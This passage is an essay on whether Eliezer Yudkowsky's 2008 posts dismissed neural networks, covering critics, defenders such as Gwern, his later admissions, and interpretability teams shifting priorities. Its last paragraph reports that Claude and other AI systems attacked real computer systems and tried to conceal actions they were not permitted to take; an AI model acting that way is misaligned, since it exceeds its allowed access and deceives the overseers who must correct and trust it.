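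Critics also questioned the history of flight. One commenter pointed out that the Wright brothers had copied their main innovation, steering by twisting the wings, from birds. The brothers also relied heavily on wind tunnel tests and much less on theory. A defender accepted the correction but replied that the brothers' confidence that the machine would fly had not come from its likeness to a bird.

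### Five ways around understanding

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, posted on 7 December 2008, opens with a conversation he remembers. A man with no technical background asks Yudkowsky whether he is using neural networks in his work on AI. "I think emphatically not," Yudkowsky says. The man protests that they are wonderful because they solve problems and nobody has any idea how. Yudkowsky does not deny that they solve problems, but he answers that it is bad not to know how your AI works, and that even if someone could build an AI that way, it might go out and slaughter orphans.

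He then listed five proposals of a kind he often heard:

- calculate how many operations the brain performs per second, buy a supercomputer to match, and run the most advanced neural network algorithms available on it;
- wait for the Internet to become so huge and complex that it is intelligent;
- give a computer a very large number of common-sense facts;
- scan a human brain and duplicate its parts;
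- evolve an AI, as natural selection evolved humans.

He wrote that all five are ways to believe that you can build AI without understanding intelligence, and allowed that such a belief is "not necessarily false". He said that copying the brain and evolving an AI would both work eventually, although evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He did not say this about running neural networks on a supercomputer, which is the closest of the five to what AI companies later did.

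One critic took this as a confident dismissal. When another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had not ruled the method out, the critic agreed that Yudkowsky had only declined to guarantee it, but still found the tone extremely sceptical. That is a reasonable reading of the list, but the post explicitly predicts only that hopes "tend to be unjustified" when people lack insight, and Yudkowsky applied this to symbolic AI too. He complained that the connectionists had listed the older school's faults for years without asking how logical deductions were supposed to produce intelligence, because they could not have answered the same question about their own networks.

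Yudkowsky had also told the man that it is hard to build a flying machine without a concept of lift. The critic answered with the example of the Montgolfier brothers, who thought that smoke, rather than hot air, lifted their balloon. Their theory was wrong, but they could watch what rose over a fire, build something and try again.

Hanson, too, doubted that AI would come from a few great insights, since some systems are just a mass of details that one has to master. But he didn't foresee deep learning. The day before, in *Shared AI Wins*, he had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Yudkowsky asked whether a growing baby didn't do something like that. Hanson replied that babies are born with a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and Yudkowsky said he imagined an AI in much the same way, but with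 substantially less built in at the start.

Modern networks are closer to Yudkowsky's side of that exchange, and critics who quote only his jokes about neural networks give a lopsided picture of what he thought machines could learn. He did, however, insist on building in rules of reasoning from the start. Hanson was right, though, that an AI would have to inherit much of what humans already know. Language models do this by training on human writing, rather like the machine in the parable that was to get its arithmetic from the Web.

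### How critics use the posts now

These passages were used against Yudkowsky in a dispute about whether AI will kill everyone. Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (March 2023) responded to a podcast on which Yudkowsky had argued that it almost certainly will. Pope thought that human values are less complex than Yudkowsky supposes and that existing training methods may be able to instil them.

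In the comments, another critic brought up the posts from 2008. Yudkowsky now doubted that a trained network could acquire human values without the machinery that evolution had put into the brain. The critic argued that he had once been just as scornful of the idea that a network could think without being very like a brain, and had missed the modern AI revolution as a result. The critic likened his old condition to a rule that nothing can fly unless it is as similar to birds as birds are to one another, which aeroplanes disprove.

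Whether aeroplanes also refute Yudkowsky depends on what he meant by "expect" when he wrote about building a neural network and expecting it to think. He may have meant that a network's resemblance to the brain is not enough reason to expect it to think. Aeroplanes don't contradict that, because having wings was not enough reason to trust the first one. If he meant instead that the network would not think, he was wrong. The critic later edited the comment to clarify that this second reading was an interpretation.

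In the comments on "The 'Outside the Box' Box", a critic collected several of the passages, along with a remark that Yudkowsky was "no fan of neurons", and asked how likely he would have been to write each one if he had expected neural networks to work, and if he hadn't. Yudkowsky set out this method himself in *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*. Passages like these favour the view that he doubted neural networks would work, though each further one adds less evidence than the first because people tend to repeat their jokes.

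The critic's opponent in that thread suggested that Yudkowsky might have hidden any high hopes for networks because he thought them dangerous. The critic replied that Yudkowsky could have kept quiet, or published a coded prediction to reveal later. The test makes it very unlikely that Yudkowsky foresaw deep learning, but the opponent had never claimed that he did, and accepted the posts as evidence against Yudkowsky's taste in research. The test does much less to show whether Yudkowsky was sure that networks would fail or was just tired of hearing about them, because he would have made the same jokes either way.

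Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* puts the charge more mildly. It is a review, published in the magazine Asterisk in September 2025, of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares. Collier writes that Yudkowsky was for years "highly skeptical of neural networks", as mainstream AI researchers were, and credits him with admitting the mistake. She objects more to his drawing the same conclusions about the trained networks in the book as he drew in 2008 about AI systems written by hand.

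Someone who quoted the review in a discussion of fundraising by Yudkowsky's institute added, from memory, that as late as 2015 or 2016 he still thought symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to lead to AGI. In January 2026, after finding the old Facebook comments, the same person reported misremembering important details and told readers to treat the recollection as unreliable.

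## The case that critics misread him, and what he later conceded

Yudkowsky's defenders disagree with the critics about what he was objecting to in these passages. Both sides quote "Logical or Connectionist AI?", a post of 17 November 2008 in which he explained how neural networks work and what he disliked about how people talked about them.

### What he objected to in 2008

Yudkowsky wrote that people outside AI often asked him whether he built neural networks or expert systems (programs made of hand-written rules), as if asking whether he was a good witch or a bad witch. He thought marketing had created this choice, so he went through the history without the marketing.

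Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957 multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results and answered yes or no according to the sign of the total. Whenever it got a training example wrong, the training procedure nudged the weights toward the right answer. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out that it could never learn XOR, the rule "one or the other but not both". The proof is short. Let the inputs *a* and *b* each be 0 or 1, and let the Perceptron answer yes whenever

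w₁a + w₂b + c > 0

The answer must be no when both inputs are 0, so c cannot be positive. It must be yes when only one input is 1, so w₁ + c and w₂ + c are both positive, and so is their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2c. Since c is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + c must be positive too. The Perceptron therefore outputs yes when both inputs are 1, when it should output no.

Adding layers doesn't help if every unit outputs a weighted sum, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Other kinds of unit can avoid this problem, but for years nobody knew how to train layers of them. Backpropagation provided a way. Yudkowsky found it so simple in hindsight that he would have guessed it took three days at most to invent, but by his count it took seventeen years.

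He wrote that backpropagation turned out to "work well in real life on a wide class of tractable problems". He also thought neural networks involved deeper mathematics than symbolic AI's syllogisms, and compared the two to Newton and Aristotle. These remarks make it unlikely that he considered neural networks worthless.

Yudkowsky complained that promoters of neural networks had left out the mathematics and sold them as a rebellion of chaos against order. They argued that logical systems had failed to produce real AI, so intelligence wasn't logical, so the field needed neural networks. Yudkowsky answered that a computer stops working if you pull out the power cord, but this doesn't show that a better computer would have no processor or fans. Similarly, a thousand failed logic programs are no evidence that a neural network will succeed.

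The forecast he made in the post was about symbolic AI, which he believed would not produce general intelligence even on a computer "the size of the moon". All he wrote about neural networks was that they had also been "failing" for 30 years, which he explained as "not yet succeeding", and that he didn't think this supported any conclusion. As in "The 'Outside the Box' Box", he was mocking people who still called networks the new revolutionary idea.

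One defender pointed out that Yudkowsky had also praised a robot that ran on a neural network. The robot learned to run in about a minute using some twenty artificial neurons, each with its own name and equation. A critic replied that Yudkowsky liked the robot because its builders had copied the network from biology in detail and knew exactly how it worked. The critic was right, and Yudkowsky's praise for the robot is little evidence of what he expected from large networks that nobody understands.

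His comments on Google's translation software are more useful to the defence. Someone told him that the software was a triumph for the chaotic side, because the team had built an Arabic translator though none of them spoke Arabic. Yudkowsky replied that the algorithms were well understood, and that the team's ignorance of Arabic mattered no more than whether the programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, were poor chess players. So he did not always require programmers to understand what their machine had learned, as long as they understood how it learned. This standard is milder than the one in "Artificial Addition" a year earlier, and the people who trained GPT-3 came much closer to meeting it.

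### "No fan of neurons"

The remark critics quote from this post comes from the comments. Someone signing as Marvin Minsky accused Yudkowsky of not having read *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book by Minsky and Papert. The commenter argued that even networks with many layers could not tell whether a picture showed one connected object or several, unless they had about as many layers as the picture had points. The commenter also suggested that connectionists kept quiet about such failures, perhaps for fear of losing their investors.

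Yudkowsky replied that he had never said backpropagation invalidated the book. He said he wasn't too surprised if nobody had trained a network to recognise connectedness in general, since most networks detected local features and connectedness is a property of the whole picture. He added, "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts."

A defender thought the context mattered because Yudkowsky was answering Minsky, an opponent of neural networks, and the networks people admired then were different from today's. That context explains why Yudkowsky brought up the subject. But he also referred readers to his other posts, so he was describing a general attitude and not just being polite to Minsky.

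The claim that he was attacking bad arguments therefore holds for most of "Logical or Connectionist AI?". Another defender added that someone can believe something and still think nearly everyone who believes it has poor reasons. That is possible, but nothing in the post suggests that Yudkowsky privately believed large neural networks would lead to AGI, and the remark about neurons suggests he didn't.

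### The objection from safety

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who argued early on that scaling would work, offered a different defence in 2023. Gwern wrote that Yudkowsky had "never denied that neural nets can work" and objected mainly to their being black boxes. By this account, Yudkowsky thought that nobody could make such a system safe enough to trust with great power, but that a system designed from the start to be mathematically tractable might be made safe.

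"Logical or Connectionist AI?" is poor evidence for this. In it, Yudkowsky called a neural network "more analyzable" than a logic program, because it did more of the real work on a chip, where he could look at it. With a logic program, whoever typed in that Socrates was human had already done much of the thinking in their head. He mentioned safety only to make an argument that applies to every kind of AI: theory takes a long time to develop, so people should not put off work on Friendly AI on the grounds that AI is 30 years away.

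Yudkowsky did make Gwern's objection elsewhere in the same year. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he wrote that neural networks "are opaque" and that nobody could easily change this. He counted them among techniques that had grown more powerful over decades, and complained that their developers had not been thinking about Friendly AI. In his "nightmare scenario", the world would end up with mature, powerful, publicly available techniques that could be combined into an unsafe AI, while building a safe one would require redoing thirty years of work from scratch.

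This is the best evidence the defenders have. He published it years before deep learning took off around 2012, so he did not invent the safety objection afterwards to excuse a bad forecast. It also contradicts "more analyzable" less than it seems to, because a network can be easier to inspect than a logic program whose symbols get their meaning from the person who typed them, and still be far too opaque for the AI he had in mind, which would rewrite itself many times without ever changing its goal.

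Gwern still goes too far when he calls safety the main objection. In the posts that critics quote, Yudkowsky mostly argued that people had no good reason to expect intelligence from their networks. He told the man in "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" that such an AI might slaughter orphans, but he raised this as a further problem in case the method worked. Gwern's "never denied" is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's statement in "Artificial Addition" that an idea won't work until you know it will.

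Gwern also relied on memories of reading Yudkowsky since about 2003 on SL4, an early mailing list about superhuman AI. By Gwern's account, Yudkowsky consistently said there that such methods would be extremely dangerous when they worked. Someone else had the impression that Yudkowsky also thought logical and probabilistic methods were more powerful, not just safer, and asked for links. The two views are compatible, because a person can doubt that a method will work and also fear what would happen if it did, and Yudkowsky's writing from 2008 expresses both the doubt and the fear.

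A self-described connectionist objected that none of this helps Yudkowsky much if the safer approaches never had a chance. This is a strong objection to his research plans, but it does not change the fact that he had warned that neural networks were opaque.

### What other people expected

Gwern admitted that Yudkowsky had been wrong about when neural networks would succeed, but said that nearly everyone on LessWrong who looked at them had been wrong too. Gwern had been interested in them because human brains are neural networks, so some network must be capable of general intelligence. But artificial ones seemed extremely far from it. Gwern wrote that even Jürgen Schmidhuber, a leading researcher who enthusiastically promoted his laboratory's work, had nothing better to show than winning a contest to read simple handwritten digits.

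A reader who replied to Gwern thought there had been more promise than this, and called the work Geoffrey Hinton presented in a 2007 lecture at Google the first qualitative leap in decades. Hinton, a neural network researcher, described a network whose layers narrowed to a few dozen units and then widened again. He trained it to reproduce the image of a handwritten character it was given. Since everything had to pass through the narrow middle, the network had to find a compact description of the character. A second, small network then learned from labelled examples which description went with which character. The first stage needed no labels, so Hinton could use a great deal of data.

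Both could be right, since the method was new and the task was still reading handwriting. An observer in 2008 could reasonably have expected further progress on such tasks, but would have needed some other reason to expect AGI.

Shane Legg, who later helped found DeepMind, had such reasons. According to Gwern, Legg expected deep learning to reach human level in the mid-2020s, partly because computers kept getting faster. That forecast looks far better today than the common opinion of 2008. Another reason was that he was enthusiastic about recent discoveries about the brain, but Gwern noted that DeepMind has since forgotten or abandoned most of the research those discoveries inspired. Hans Moravec also did well by extrapolating computing power, but in Gwern's view he paid too little attention to training and expected too much of robots.

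Many rationalists did dismiss neural networks, but mainstream AI researchers were sceptical too, as Collier noted. The rationalists had hoped to do better than the experts by reasoning more carefully, and on this question most of them did not. Gwern later did, and credited this to following deep learning research closely. The connectionist critic made a similar point, complaining that some rationalists still got their beliefs about AI from the old Sequences instead of the research.

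Others made the same mistake, which excuses Yudkowsky's forecast more than his tone. He could have said that he thought neural networks were decades from working without comparing their supporters to ageing hippies.

### Whether he kept quiet on purpose

The theory that Yudkowsky hid high hopes for neural networks because he thought them dangerous would fit anything he wrote. Praise for networks would count as his honest opinion, and silence or mockery would count as hiding it. By the standard of his own essay, the theory doesn't concentrate its probability mass on any particular outcome.

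The coded prediction that one critic mentioned would have made it checkable. A forecaster can run a written prediction through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, and publish only the code. Nobody can recover the prediction from it, but when the forecaster later reveals the text, anyone can confirm that it produces the same code. The defenders have not produced such a record for Yudkowsky, and that counts slightly against the theory. Suppose we thought there was a 10% chance that he secretly expected neural networks to succeed, and that half the people in that position would have left some proof. Finding none lowers the chance to about 5%:

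(0.10 × 0.5) ÷ (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 0.05

These numbers are invented. One defender argued that people should lose credit only for wrong predictions, not for predictions they never made. That may be a fair way to judge forecasters, but it isn't evidence that the secret forecast existed. Yudkowsky's later statements also suggest that it didn't.

### What he conceded

In November 2023, *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?* (Bouchard, 2023) compared Yudkowsky's remarks from 2008 with his TED talk from 2023. In the talk, Yudkowsky guessed that AI would become smarter than humanity after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the network design behind GPT-3 and its successors. Bouchard had searched Yudkowsky's published writing for an explanation of the change and had trouble finding one.

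One reader guessed that it was AlphaGo, having once heard someone who worked at Yudkowsky's institute say that the program's 2016 victory surprised Yudkowsky. Another person seemed to remember him commenting publicly at the time. This is hearsay, and many Go experts were also surprised.

Better evidence comes from a 2021 argument about forecasting with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which Yudkowsky listed people who had made bold, correct predictions. He credited Demis Hassabis of DeepMind with predicting "that deep learning would work at all", and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, with predicting that stacking more layers would lead to GPT-2 and GPT-3 instead of petering out. He claimed other successes for himself, such as recognising early how important AGI would be and coming off better than Hanson in their debate. He would have had every reason to mention a correct forecast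 about neural networks if he had made one.

He was still not convinced that the existing methods would be enough. In a post later that year about a forecast that put AGI around 2050, he wrote that three decades was long enough for some big changes of approach, but that if the world ended in 2025, it might be with neural networks much like the ones already in use.

Yudkowsky made his plainest admission on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2023. He recalled telling people that stacking more transformer layers would not lead all the way to AGI, then said that GPT-4 had gone "past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us". When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, Yudkowsky said yes.

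A LessWrong writer took this admission as proof that Yudkowsky had thought neural networks wouldn't work. Gwern asked which neural networks the writer meant, since Yudkowsky had been talking about deep learning, one of several waves of connectionism, and might still have expected a later wave to succeed. Gwern was right about the scope of the admission. Transformers did not exist in 2008, so Yudkowsky cannot have been withdrawing a prediction he made then. But the admission also shows that he had underestimated how far the method could go, as well as being wrong about timing.

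The claim that Yudkowsky favoured symbolic AI until 2015 or later rests on Bouchard's memory, which became more definite over the years. In 2023 Bouchard recalled reading a Facebook discussion from sometime between 2014 and 2017. He remembered Yudkowsky saying in it that deep learning was not the royal road to AGI and, "less clearly", that Yudkowsky leaned toward symbolic AI. In later comments Bouchard described a direct exchange in which Yudkowsky expected symbolic AI to succeed and deep learning to fail. When someone pointed out that Yudkowsky had ruled out symbolic AI in 2008, Bouchard suggested that Yudkowsky might have changed his mind after that. Another commenter noted that many methods are neither deep learning nor hand-written logic, so doubting one doesn't mean favouring the other.

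Since Bouchard's correction of January 2026, critics should drop this claim unless someone publishes a comment in which Yudkowsky endorsed symbolic AI. They can still say that he had doubts about deep learning, because he admitted to them himself.

An employee of Yudkowsky's institute argued in 2025 that the whole question was a side issue. By this account, Yudkowsky was always fairly agnostic about which method would lead to AGI, and some of his guesses were wrong. But his warning concerned any sufficiently powerful system, much as someone can be sure that a strong chess program will win without knowing which moves it will make. Bouchard replied that whether trained networks resemble human minds matters a great deal to whether they will kill us. The reply is reasonable as far as the warning goes, but both Bouchard and the employee accept that Yudkowsky guessed wrong about neural networks.

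### Building AI without understanding it

The remaining dispute is over the idea behind "Artificial Addition", that people who don't understand intelligence will not manage to build it. Yudkowsky no longer defends this as a forecast. *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to his 2025 book with Soares, opens by granting that AI has recently advanced because developers found ways to "grow" AIs, not because they understood intelligence better. Attempts to understand it had led to years of dead ends.

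Yudkowsky and Soares still hold that intelligence can be understood in principle, and some of their reasons go back to 2007. Vitalists thought that life would stay mysterious forever, and they were wrong. Intelligence also shows regularities, since the brains that evolved to chip handaxes later designed nuclear reactors without needing a new part. Computer scientists have already defined exactly what it means for one hypothesis to be simpler than another, or to fit the evidence better. Deep Blue's programmers could explain every part of it, so at least one machine that plays chess better than any human is fully understood.

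These are good reasons to think that a science of intelligence is possible, but they don't show that anyone needs one to build a capable machine. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim otherwise. They allow that ChatGPT might remain hard to understand even after decades of study, because the machinery behind one behaviour could be scattered over a thousand places in the network. They conclude that scaling up something like it to superintelligence would be an extremely bad idea. In 2007 Yudkowsky argued that such methods would fail, and now he argues that their success would be dangerous, as he also warned in 2008.

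Two leading teams that study how trained networks work inside no longer make a complete explanation their main goal. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand a network completely by breaking it into components and describing how they produce its behaviour. Such an explanation would have been the kind of model with moving parts that Yudkowsky demanded in *The Futility of Emergence*. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reported that over the past year the team had shifted toward work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

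Lindsey gives practical reasons for the shift. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to check. This makes methods that inspect a network's internal activity more urgent. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic's researchers have to investigate a model their own company trained to find out why.
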